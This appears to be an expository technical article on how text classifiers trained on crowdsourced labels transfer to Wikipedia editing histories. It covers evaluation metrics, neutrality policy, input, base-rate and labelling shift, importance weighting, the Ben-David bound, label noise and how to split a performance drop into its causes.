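# Transfer of text classifiers from crowdsourced training sets to real editing histories

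## Crowdsourced labels, editing histories and how they differ

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes, such as spam and not spam, or biased and neutral. Developers usually build one by supervised training. They collect examples, label each one with its class, and adjust the program until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The program then classifies unlabelled text. How well it does this depends partly on how closely the new text, called the target data, resembles the text used in training, called the source data. Researchers call it transfer when performance on the source data carries over to the target data.

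Text classifiers are often applied to Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) lists classifiers that predict whether editors will undo a change, whether a sentence needs a citation, and whether an edit breached the neutrality policy. Labels for such classifiers come from two sources. Researchers can pay online workers to read and mark sentences, which produces crowdsourced labels. These workers usually do not belong to the community whose text they judge. Researchers can also infer labels, called edit labels, from the editing history, the stored sequence of all versions of a page. For example, if an editor rewrote a sentence and left a comment about point of view, the old wording is labelled as biased.

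People often apply classifiers trained on crowdsourced labels to editing histories. The sentences there are different, positive cases may be much rarer, and different people decide what counts as positive.

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a classifier scores each of 100 sentences on how likely it is to be biased, and its developer flags only the sentences in the highest score band. The counts below are invented.

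| Classifier's score | Labelled biased | Labelled neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Middle (not flagged) | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Low (not flagged) | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that carry the positive label, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of positive sentences that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. It does not count the 70 neutral sentences that the classifier correctly did not flag.

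Plain accuracy also counts true negatives, and is 0.85. A rule that flags nothing would reach 0.80, because 80% of the sentences are neutral. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on positive cases (0.75) and on negative cases (70 of 80, or 0.875), which gives 0.81. A rule that ignores the text always gets 0.50.

F1 needs its own baseline, usually the always-positive baseline, which labels every sentence biased. Here that baseline has a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.33, and the classifier's 0.67 is a real improvement. If half of the sentences had been biased, the baseline would also have scored 0.67.

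These figures depend on where the developer sets the threshold for flagging. If the middle band were flagged too, recall would rise from 0.75 to 0.90, and the share of neutral sentences wrongly flagged would rise from 0.125 to 0.375. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against that false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen biased sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting half. It is 0.85 in the table, compared with 0.50 for a classifier that guesses.

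Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between people who label the same items. The same table can illustrate it if "flagged" stands for one person's verdict and the column for another's. The two agree on 85 sentences, but people who both say "neutral" most of the time will often agree by luck. Alpha corrects for this by subtracting from 1 the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from chance. The observed disagreement is 15 in 100, or 0.15. The 200 pooled verdicts consist of 45 "biased" and 155 "neutral", so two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 45 × 155 / (200 × 199), or 0.35. Alpha is 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It also works with many judges and with missing judgments, which suits crowdsourcing.

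Correcting for chance agreement can completely change how reliable labels appear. In *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), two coders read 100 comments that Wikipedia editors had left on their changes and marked any that were inappropriate. The coders agreed on 98% of the comments, but Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two judges, was −0.01 because almost no comments were inappropriate and the coders never marked the same one.

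### How researchers make a crowdsourced set

Biased sentences are scarce in ordinary text, so researchers who sampled at random would pay workers to read thousands of neutral ones. They often sample instead from places where they expect bias, such as articles that carry a warning or sentences with loaded words. The share of biased sentences in the finished set therefore depends on that choice and is a poor estimate of the share on Wikipedia.

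Workers then receive instructions, which include a definition, some examples, and often a few test questions to screen out careless workers. Several workers judge each sentence, and the majority vote determines its label. Many researchers then discard the sentences on which the workers split. For example, if four of five workers must agree, a sentence that divides them three to two is dropped. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because a classifier used on the encyclopedia still has to classify such sentences.

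Crowdsourcing can also introduce patterns that a model learns instead of the task. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes such patterns in datasets for natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is independent of another. Researchers found that models could often give the right answer from the second sentence alone, because certain words, such as negations, tended to appear with the label "contradiction". Models trained on these datasets did poorly on other datasets for the same task. Workers who only label existing sentences cannot introduce this flaw. But if researchers used a list of loaded words to pick the sentences, a classifier may learn to detect those words instead of learning the task.

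### What an editing history holds

Kaffee and Johnson (2024), in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination*, argue against treating Wikipedia as a fixed body of text for crowdworkers to annotate. They recommend building tests from editors' own decisions, mainly because language models have already seen the articles in training. Editing histories record many of those decisions.

Each time an editor saves a page, the software stores a new version, or revision. Each revision has a numerical identifier, the time, the author and a comment in which the author can summarise the change (Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper, 2021, *Wiki-Reliability*). Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, processed the full history of the French Wikipedia's articles up to April 2026 and counted 153.6 million revisions of 2.75 million articles, about 56 per article.

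The history stores whole versions, so the changes between them have to be found by comparison, and the result is called a diff. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, divide the work into three steps: splitting both versions into units such as sentences, matching each old unit with its new counterpart, and finding the words that differ within each pair. They distinguish an edit, which is one coherent change, from a revision, which may contain many edits. They also distinguish what an editor did (insert, delete, merge) from why.

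Every label derived from matching depends on a judgment about when two sentences count as versions of the same one. Joubert counts them as such if a measure of character difference between them is 0.5 or less. Changing "a political principle" to "a political ideology" in a short French sentence gives 0.14, so it counts as an update. A thorough rewrite may exceed 0.5 and be recorded as a deletion and an unrelated addition. A researcher looking for sentences that editors rewrote for neutrality would then miss some of the most heavily rewritten ones.

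Edit comments are the usual evidence of an editor's reasons, but many are missing, vague or misleading. Šakota and colleagues found more than 500,000 edits without a comment on the English Wikipedia in August 2023. In their sample of 100 edits, at least one coder thought the comment explained why the editor made the change in 46 cases, and both thought so in only 26. Both coders judged 23 of the comments misleading or too vague, and at least one coder judged 46 that way. A search for comments that mention "POV" (point of view, the editors' shorthand for a neutrality problem) therefore misses neutrality repairs that editors made without saying so.

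Reverts are changes that undo earlier ones. Software finds them by computing a short fingerprint of each version's text and looking for repeats. Joubert marks a revision as reverting if its fingerprint matches one of the 15 before it, and marks the revisions in between as reverted. By that test, 5.3% of revisions on the French Wikipedia were reverted and 4.2% reverted others. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research that found fingerprints can detect 94% of reverts. This method can miss edits that undo only part of an earlier change.

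Both projects exclude reverted revisions before deriving anything from the text. This is sensible protection against vandalism, since a prankster who adds a warning to a page should not create a label. But it also leaves out clear judgments about neutrality, such as an editor's decision to throw out a slanted paragraph within the hour.

Maintenance templates are warnings that editors place on a page, such as "citation needed" on a sentence or a banner marking an article's neutrality as disputed. Wong and colleagues used ten of these templates as labels. For each one, they took the first revision carrying it as a positive example and the next unreverted revision without it as the matching negative. The neutrality template yielded 5,214 pairs, and the template for articles with no references yielded 389,966. The neutrality banner covers an article or a section, so it does not identify the sentence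 at fault.

### What neutrality means on Wikipedia

Editors who remove bias apply a written policy, the neutral point of view (NPOV). It dates from February 2001 and was the English Wikipedia's first policy, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* by the Wikipedia editor Risker (2026). The fullest account for researchers is *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Northwestern University and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. It quotes the English policy, under which articles should represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias".

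The policy has two parts, tone and due weight. On tone, an article should not state an opinion as a fact ("so-and-so is the greatest") or a fact as an opinion ("Scientists believe that the Earth is round"). Due weight means that each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Flat-Earth belief can have its own article but should take up little or no space in the article on the Earth. The policy does not require balance between the sides or a mild tone overall, so an article may be damning if most of its sources are.

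This is why a sentence often cannot be judged alone. Johnson and colleagues give the example of calling someone a dictator, which may be slanted in one article and an accurate reflection of the sources in another. A worker or classifier shown only the sentence does not see those sources. In their view, simple classifiers working on isolated excerpts are largely adequate for tone. Judging weight requires comparing the whole article with its sources, and sometimes examining a whole topic area, since a set of balanced articles can still be lopsided if only one side's scandals have articles. A crowdsourced set of single sentences can therefore cover the part of the policy that concerns tone but little of the rest, whereas editors make changes to address both tone and weight.

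The policy also varies between language editions. Johnson and colleagues found a formal policy page in 126 of more than 300 editions. Risker reports that many smaller editions had no text of their own or only linked to the English one, and in June 2026 a working group put a short common standard up for discussion. An edit label from the German Wikipedia may therefore not mean the same thing as one from a small edition without a written rule.

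Some scholars dispute the definition itself. Heather Ford, a professor of communications at the University of Technology Sydney, objected in *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025) that the draft of the guidance treated Wikipedia's idea of neutrality as the only valid one, although people often dispute what makes a source reliable and what counts as consensus among sources. The objection matters more if a classifier is used to judge whether Wikipedia is neutral than if it is used to predict what editors would change. A classifier trained on edit labels can at best reproduce the community's standard, whether or not that standard is sound.

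### An edit is an action

Crowdworkers label every sentence in a set, whereas editors act on a few sentences and leave the rest alone. A sentence may go unedited for many reasons, for example because nobody with the time and inclination read it, because a reader noticed the slant but did not care to argue, or because the dispute went to the talk page. Wong and colleagues similarly note that an article without a warning template may have a problem that no experienced editor has reviewed yet.

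The effect on scores can be considerable. If the labels in the table above came from edits, "neutral" would only mean that nobody had changed the sentence. If 4 of the 10 supposed false alarms were biased sentences that nobody had fixed yet, the true precision would be 19 of 25, or 0.76, rather than 0.60. Some of the 70 unflagged "neutral" sentences may also be biased, which would lower recall. The number of biased sentences in either group cannot be determined from edit labels alone.

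Wong and colleagues use the repaired version of an article as the negative example. This partly avoids the problem, because an editor looked at the page and removed the warning. It also holds the topic constant, since both versions belong to the same article. However, the resulting set is split evenly between positive and negative examples, a proportion no real encyclopedia has.

The reason for an edit is also not always apparent from the change itself. Johnson and colleagues describe the removal of a passage about a controversy, which looks like whitewashing. But editors may be moving the passage to its own article or looking for better sources, or the editor who added it may have been banned from the topic at the time. They advise reading comments, logs and discussions before drawing conclusions, which is feasible only for small sets of edits.

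### Input shift, base-rate shift and labelling shift

Three kinds of difference between source and target have standard definitions. Here x is a text and y is its label. In input shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but the rule that links a text to its label, P(y|x), stays the same. In base-rate shift, the share of positive cases, P(y), changes, but the distribution of texts within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In labelling shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same text would get a different label. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives these definitions under the names covariate, prior probability and concept shift.

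Wikipedia has examples of each:

- Input shift: Johnson and colleagues warn against running tone classifiers trained on Wikipedia's edits over other publications, because a difference in score may reflect only the encyclopedia's unusual style.
- Base-rate shift: the number of sentences on the English Wikipedia that lack citations has fallen steadily over ten years, so a detector of uncited claims trained on old versions meets fewer positive cases today.
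- Labelling shift: editors now treat the technology site CNET as generally reliable only for material from before October 2020. A sentence resting on a 2021 CNET article became badly sourced when they settled on that rule, though not a letter of it had changed.

Moving from crowdworkers to editors can also produce labelling shift, because different people apply the rule. One sign of this comes from *Seeing Like an AI*, in which Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models rewriting text for neutrality may apply the rules in ways that appeal to the public but differ from how the community's experts apply them.

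Terms in this area are used inconsistently. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) uses "label shift" to mean base-rate shift, whereas *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it to mean labelling shift. The formulas are a safer guide than the names, but a change in the base rate usually also changes P(y|x) for ambiguous sentences, because a borderline sentence is more likely to be positive where positives are common. This differs from labelling shift because no one has changed their labelling standard.

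Real targets combine shifts in inputs, base rates and the labels given to the same text. Pages about biology have better references than pages about the military, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), so both the vocabulary and the base rate change when a detector of uncited claims is trained on one topic and applied to the other. The kind of shift also depends on what the classifier reads. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input also names the product, the labels no longer conflict and only an input shift remains. Similarly, the labels for "dictator" no longer conflict if the classifier also sees the article's sources.

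### Two meanings of a stable score

When researchers call a classifier's performance stable, they may mean that one trained classifier scores about the same on the target as on the source, or that classifiers trained on different sets score about the same on one target. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for each. The source drop is a classifier's score on source data minus its score on target data. The target drop compares two classifiers on target data, and is the score of the one trained on target data minus the score of the one trained on source data.

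Calderon and colleagues give an example in which the source drop and the target drop differ widely. A model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on both B and C, a source drop of 15 each time. A model trained on B scores only 80 on B, so the target drop there is 5. A model trained on C scores 70 on C, which is lower than the model from A, so the 15 points lost on C reflect a harder domain. In more than 14,000 moves between domains across seven language tasks, they found that a harder domain often explained a large source drop. Their domains are mostly topics and genres, such as reviews of books and of appliances, so the results are more relevant to input shift than to a change in who does the labelling.

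With editing histories, the two measures can disagree in either direction. Suppose a classifier trained on crowdsourced labels has an F1 of 0.70 on both its own test set and edit labels. It is perfectly stable by the first measure, but if a classifier trained on edits reaches 0.85 on the same edit labels, training on crowdsourced labels has lowered F1 by 15 points. Now suppose the crowd-trained classifier falls from 0.85 to 0.60 and the edit-trained one also gets 0.60. The choice of training set did not cause this fall. Noise in the edit labels may be limiting both classifiers' scores.

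The target drop is more informative for choosing between training sets, but it is harder to obtain because it requires enough labelled target data to train a second classifier. Someone with that much data would often not need the crowdsourced set.

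## What theory says about a classifier moved to new text

Each kind of shift affects a classifier's scores differently and calls for a different remedy. A researcher with labelled source data and unlabelled target text can correct for input shift or base-rate shift if only one of them is present. Labelling shift is harder to correct, because unlabelled sentences contain no information about how editors would judge them. In the formulas below, p is a probability in the source data and q is the corresponding probability in the target data. Numbers in worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

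### Input shift and importance weights

Suppose 80% of the sentences in a crowdsourced set contain a loaded word and 20% are plain, while on Wikipedia 10% contain a loaded word and 90% are plain. In both places, the classifier misjudges 10% of the loaded sentences and 30% of the plain ones. Its error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 14% on the crowdsourced set and 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 28% on Wikipedia. The error doubles because the mix of sentences is different, even though the labelling rule and the classifier's error rate on each kind of sentence are the same.

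Importance weighting recovers the 28% from the source data. Each source text x receives the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The weight is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for loaded sentences and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for plain ones, and the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 4.5 × 0.30 = 0.28. This works because

Σ q(x) · error(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · error(x).

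Developers can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a plain sentence counts 36 times as much as one on a loaded sentence.

Most sentences occur only once, so nobody can estimate q(x)/p(x) by counting. The usual substitute is a domain classifier, a second model trained, without any bias labels, to tell source texts from target texts. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives a text a probability r of coming from the target, the weight is r/(1 − r). A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9.

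*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) gives the two conditions the method needs. The relation between text and label must be the same in source and target, and any text that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. The second condition, called overlap, fails if researchers choose only crowdsourced sentences that contain a word from a list of loaded words. Sentences with none of those words then have p(x) = 0 in the source, and no weighting can correct for their absence.

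An experiment with census data shows why overlap matters. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained models to predict whether people had jobs. When the training data had too many people aged 25 or under, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data had nobody over 25, reweighting could not help, but adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

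Weak overlap also makes estimates noisier. In the example above, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.125² + 0.2 × 4.5² = 4.06. An estimate from 1,000 weighted source sentences is therefore about as precise as one from 246 sentences drawn from Wikipedia (1,000 / 4.06). Lin and colleagues use the average squared weight to measure overlap.

The weights also miss anything that the model cannot read off the text. Lin and colleagues separate such omitted variables into facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and details that disappear when a model turns the text into numbers. They derive a worst-case loss:

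worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + S · σ · ν.

Here σ measures how badly the numerical form of the text predicts the loss, ν is the square root of the average squared weight, and S is the assumed strength of the omitted variables. Nobody can measure S without target labels, so the user has to pick a plausible value by comparison with observable variables.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and then on altered versions of them. The standard adjusted estimates were too optimistic on the altered problems, especially where the alteration changed a problem's logic and not just its numbers. They also trained a hate-speech classifier on comments from Reddit and applied it to comments from Gab, another social network. Allowing for omitted variables helped most at S = 0.06 in this test, and at S = 0.8 in a test on emotion ratings, where the writers' intentions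 differed between source and target. They infer that omitted variables matter little between Reddit and Gab. But both groups of comments belong to one labelled dataset, so the test is a poor guide to a move from crowdworkers to Wikipedia editors, where the main change is who does the labelling.

### Base-rate shift and precision

In pure base-rate shift, the texts within each class stay the same, so a classifier keeps its recall R and its false-positive rate F, the share of neutral sentences that it flags. Its precision changes. If π is the base rate, a share πR of all sentences are biased and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F are neutral and flagged, so

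precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 has a precision of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89 when 50% of sentences are biased. When 2% are biased, its precision is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.098) = 0.14. In 10,000 sentences at the lower rate, the classifier finds 160 of the 200 biased ones and also flags 980 neutral ones. An editor checking the flagged sentences would find about six false alarms for every real case. To reach a precision of 0.50 with the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1.6%.

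| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of the always-positive baseline | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 because it is the average of R and 1 − F, and neither depends on π. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes the same point for any number of classes. Recall averaged over the classes does not depend on how common each class is, but precision averaged over the classes does.

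The baseline column gives the F1 of a rule that labels everything positive. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) that this is the best expected F1 for a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart. If such a classifier flags c of n sentences, its expected F1 is 2cπ/(πn + c), which grows with c until it has flagged everything. On a balanced set, flagging a random half gives 0.50, while flagging everything gives 0.67. A published F1 of 0.65 on a balanced set is therefore lower than a program could get without reading the sentences. An F1 that stays at 0.70 while the base rate rises from 30% to 50% is a decline relative to the baseline, which rises from 0.46 to 0.67.

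The best threshold for flagging also changes. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy also showed that if a classifier's scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. A classifier that can reach 0.80 should flag sentences scoring 0.40 or more, and one that can reach only 0.30 should flag those scoring 0.15 or more. The probabilities also need correcting for the new base rate. If a sentence has an 80% chance of being biased where half of all sentences are, its odds are 4:1. At a base rate of 2%, the starting odds are 1:49 instead of 1:1, so the sentence's odds become 4:49, a probability of 7.5%.

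### Estimating the new base rate

A known confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier gives each verdict to each true class, allows an estimate of the new base rate without target labels. The share of target sentences that the classifier flags is s = πR + (1 − π)F. Solving for π gives

π = (s − F) / (R − F).

If the classifier above flags 11.4% of Wikipedia's sentences, the estimated share of positive sentences is (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 2%. Counting flags would give 11.4%.

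Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this to any number of classes and proved that the estimate converges to the correct value as the samples grow. With many classes the calculation becomes a set of linear equations, which *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes as q = C⁻¹q̃, where C is the confusion matrix and q̃ is the share of target texts given each verdict. The classifier may be inaccurate, but the texts within each class must be distributed as in the source, every class in the target must occur in the source, and C must be invertible, which for two classes means that R and F differ.

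When a class is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate on Wikipedia is 0.12 rather than the assumed 0.10, the classifier flags 13.4% of sentences, and the formula gives 4.8% instead of the true 2%. If the rate is 0.08, the formula gives a negative number.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested how wrong assumptions about what stays the same in new text affect estimates of the share of positive labels. Some methods, including the confusion-matrix method, assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Others assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that a given score always carries the same chance of a positive label. In simulations, a strong classifier gave tolerable estimates even under the wrong assumption, such as 52.6% when the true share was 60%. With a weak classifier, wrongly assuming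 a stable calibration curve gave 23.9% when the true share was 60%, and wrongly assuming stable score distributions within classes gave 98.0% when it was 33.4%.

They base the choice on how the data arise. A reviewer who already likes a product writes a review that expresses that opinion, so the label comes before the text, and stable classes are plausible. A reader who judges whether a review is helpful starts from the text. Crowdworkers and editors who judge whether a sentence is biased are in a similar position to the reader, which is a reason for caution about carrying R and F from a crowdsourced set to Wikipedia. The calibration curve can also move, even with an unchanged labelling rule, if different sentences now receive the same score.

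A classifier's false positive rate can be very high on new text, as a study of a different task shows. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a program that separates human from machine writing. The program looked strong on unseen domains when judged by area under the ROC curve, but at a usable threshold it labelled most of the human-written text from those domains as machine-generated. Of 10,000 test texts, 99.4% received a score within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so the scores could not be used to spot the mistakes.

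Even a good estimate of the base rate depends on the standard used to label the data. Wu and Resnick had crowdworkers label comments from August 2021 and used the labels to calibrate Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. They estimated that in 2022 toxic comments made up 12.9% of comments on news topics on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit, and they describe these as the shares that the general public would perceive as toxic. The same procedure on Wikipedia would estimate how many sentences crowdworkers would find biased, which may differ from the number editors would change.

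### Labelling shift and the Ben-David bound

The best-known general result about moving classifiers comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It sets an upper limit on the target error of any classifier h from a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers over a fixed vocabulary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d · log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ.

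- **ε_T(h) and ε_S(h)** are the error rates of h on the target and on the source. Labelled source data are enough to estimate ε_S(h).
- **D** is the divergence between the two sets of texts. For any two classifiers in the family, one can compare how often they disagree on source texts with how often they disagree on target texts. D is twice the largest such gap, estimated from samples of unlabelled text.
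- **The square-root term** allows for the finite size of those samples. It shrinks as m′, the number of unlabelled texts from each side, grows. It rises with d, the family's VC dimension, which measures how flexible its classifiers are.
- **λ** is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in the family can reach, the combined error of the best classifier for both domains.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts. By the definition of D, that rate exceeds their disagreement on source texts by at most ½D. Their disagreement on source texts is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½D + λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

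Suppose crowdworkers and editors see the same sentences but disagree on 20% of them. D is zero because the texts are identical. On each disputed sentence, any classifier is wrong by one group's standard or the other's, so λ is at least 0.20. A classifier that always matched the crowdworkers would have a source error of 0 and a target error of 20%, and no measurement on the unlabelled text would reveal the target error.

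Estimating λ requires target labels, because λ includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and add that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their own experiments on reviews of different kinds of product, they treated λ as negligible. That was reasonable, since a classifier that gives positive weight to positive words should work for both books and kitchenware. The assumption is much less safe when different people decide the source and target labels. An earlier inequality in the same paper has a separate term for the difference between the two labelling rules, which they expected to be small in practice.

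The bound is more useful for identifying which factors matter in transfer than for predicting a score. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and 6,000 unlabelled texts from each side, the square-root term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left this term out of their calculations. They approximated the divergence by training a linear classifier to separate the two domains, and for two of their source domains the result was still well above one half. However, sources that were further from the target by this approximation did give higher target error. The bound also covers only overall error, which is a poor measure of performance on rare classes.

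In hate-speech detection, datasets with the same name for the positive class can use different labelling rules. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) moved classifiers among three English datasets, Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. Davidson and HateXplain had a middle category, "offensive", so the researchers had to decide how to reduce the labels to "hate" and "not hate". In Davidson they counted a tweet as hate if most annotators chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate", a group that made up 69.8% of the hate examples. In HateXplain they dropped every post with an "offensive" majority. A post with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate" would therefore be a positive example in Davidson but excluded from HateXplain.

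Averaged over the six possible moves, a classifier trained only on the source reached an area under the curve of 0.672 on the target. A difference in base rates alone cannot lower this measure, so differences in the inputs, the labelling rule or both must contribute. Retraining the classifier on its own confident predictions for target texts, which adds no outside labels, lowered the figure to 0.647. Labels from a language model raised it to 0.861, and the best combinations of those labels with 2,000 human labels from the target reached 0.914.

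### Errors in the reference labels

The bound takes the target labels as correct, but edit labels contain mistakes. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy a, the reference labels are wrong at a rate e, and the two kinds of error are independent. With two classes, the classifier matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect classifier scores 0.90 and one with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.74. Label errors multiply the gap between two classifiers by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so at e = 0.20 a true lead of 10 points appears as 6. They can also create an apparent drop in accuracy. A classifier that is 90% accurate on both source and target scores 0.86 on the source if 5% of the labels there are wrong, and 0.78 on the target if 15% are.

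Label errors can lower measured F1 for a rare class far more than they lower measured accuracy. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences are biased, and editors have repaired only 100 of them. If a researcher labels the other 100 neutral, 99% of the labels are correct. A perfect classifier flags all 200 biased sentences, so its measured accuracy is 99%, but its measured precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67.

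That example already breaks one assumption of the formula, because all the errors fall on biased sentences. Independence fails in other ways too. Some sentences are hard for both people and programs, so both get them wrong. Crowdworkers may mark loaded words even in fair sentences, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same. If c is the share of sentences on which the classifier and the reference label are both wrong, measured accuracy is a − e + 2c. With a = 0.80 and e = 0.20, measured accuracy is 0.68 if the errors are independent (c = 0.04), 0.60 if they never coincide, and 1.00 if they always do.

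A crowd-trained classifier with a true accuracy of 0.80 on both test sets could therefore score 0.84 against crowdsourced labels that share many of its errors (c = 0.12) and 0.68 against edit labels that are equally unreliable but wrong about mostly different sentences.

All of this assumes that each sentence has a true label. Shubeli and colleagues cite research on abusive language where annotators' disagreements reflected legitimate differences in interpretation. In such cases, e depends on whose judgment counts as correct. For Wikipedia's neutrality policy, that means choosing between the public's judgment and the editors'.

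### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labelled target data, a researcher can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the change in texts and how much from the change in the labelling rule. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple split that changes the texts first and the labels afterwards. In the earlier example, changing the texts raised the error from 14% to 28%. If editors' labels then raise the error to 20% on loaded sentences and 35% on plain ones, the total becomes 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 33.5%. The change in texts accounts for 14 points of the rise and the change in the labelling rule for 5.5.

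This split requires knowing how well the classifier would do under the old labels on every kind of target text, including kinds that barely occur in the source. Cai and colleagues avoid that by comparing the two labelling rules only on texts common in both source and target. They define a shared distribution with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both have many texts. In the example, this distribution contains 35.2% loaded and 64.8% plain sentences. The drop then splits into three steps.

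| Texts | Labels | Error | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Crowdworkers | 14.00% | | |
| Shared | Crowdworkers | 22.96% | +8.96 | Inputs |
| Shared | Editors | 29.72% | +6.76 | Labelling rule |
| Target | Editors | 33.50% | +3.78 | Inputs |

Inputs now account for 12.74 points and the labelling rule for 6.76, so the answer depends somewhat on the texts chosen for the comparison.

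In practice, a domain classifier supplies the weights, which are largest for texts it cannot confidently assign to source or target. The researcher applies these weights to the text classifier's errors on labelled source and target texts to get the two middle rows. This requires enough target labels for an evaluation, but not enough to train a new model. If source and target barely overlap, as may be the case for news and encyclopedia sentences, the middle rows depend on very few texts.

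A large rise in error between source and shared texts suggests reweighting the existing training data, and a large rise between shared and target texts suggests collecting examples of the new kind. A large rise between the two sets of labels calls for new labels or more information in the input. Cai and colleagues showed that adding information can work, using an employment model trained in West Virginia whose accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. They attributed a substantial part of the loss to the labelling rule. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. For neutrality, the equivalent would be adding the article's sources.

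They also used the split to explain why one remedy failed. Some methods try to shrink the divergence in Ben-David's bound by training a model to represent source and target data similarly. On satellite images, one such method reduced the loss due to inputs but increased the loss due to the relation between representation and label, and overall accuracy on the target did not improve. Training a model to represent crowdsourced and Wikipedia sentences similarly could fail in the same way if the two groups of judges apply different standards.

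Researchers have only begun to apply such splits to text. Singh and colleagues, whose method is mainly for tabular data, also tried it on a classifier of toxic online comments. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women than on the rest. Using statistical tests, they found a subgroup of at least 5% of comments in which a change in inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5 points (p = 0.00). They found no evidence of a comparable loss from a change in labelling (p = 0.83). In the affected subgroup, the comments that mention women dealt more with politics, society, race and identity. All the comments came from one labelled collection, so a large labelling effect would have been surprising.

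*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the three-step split to panels in which language models stand in for consumers. The middle step isolates differences in the answers themselves. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features whose changed relation to the label explains the drop in performance. It cites Liu and colleagues, who found that changes in this relation were the main cause of such drops across a wide range of real shifts.

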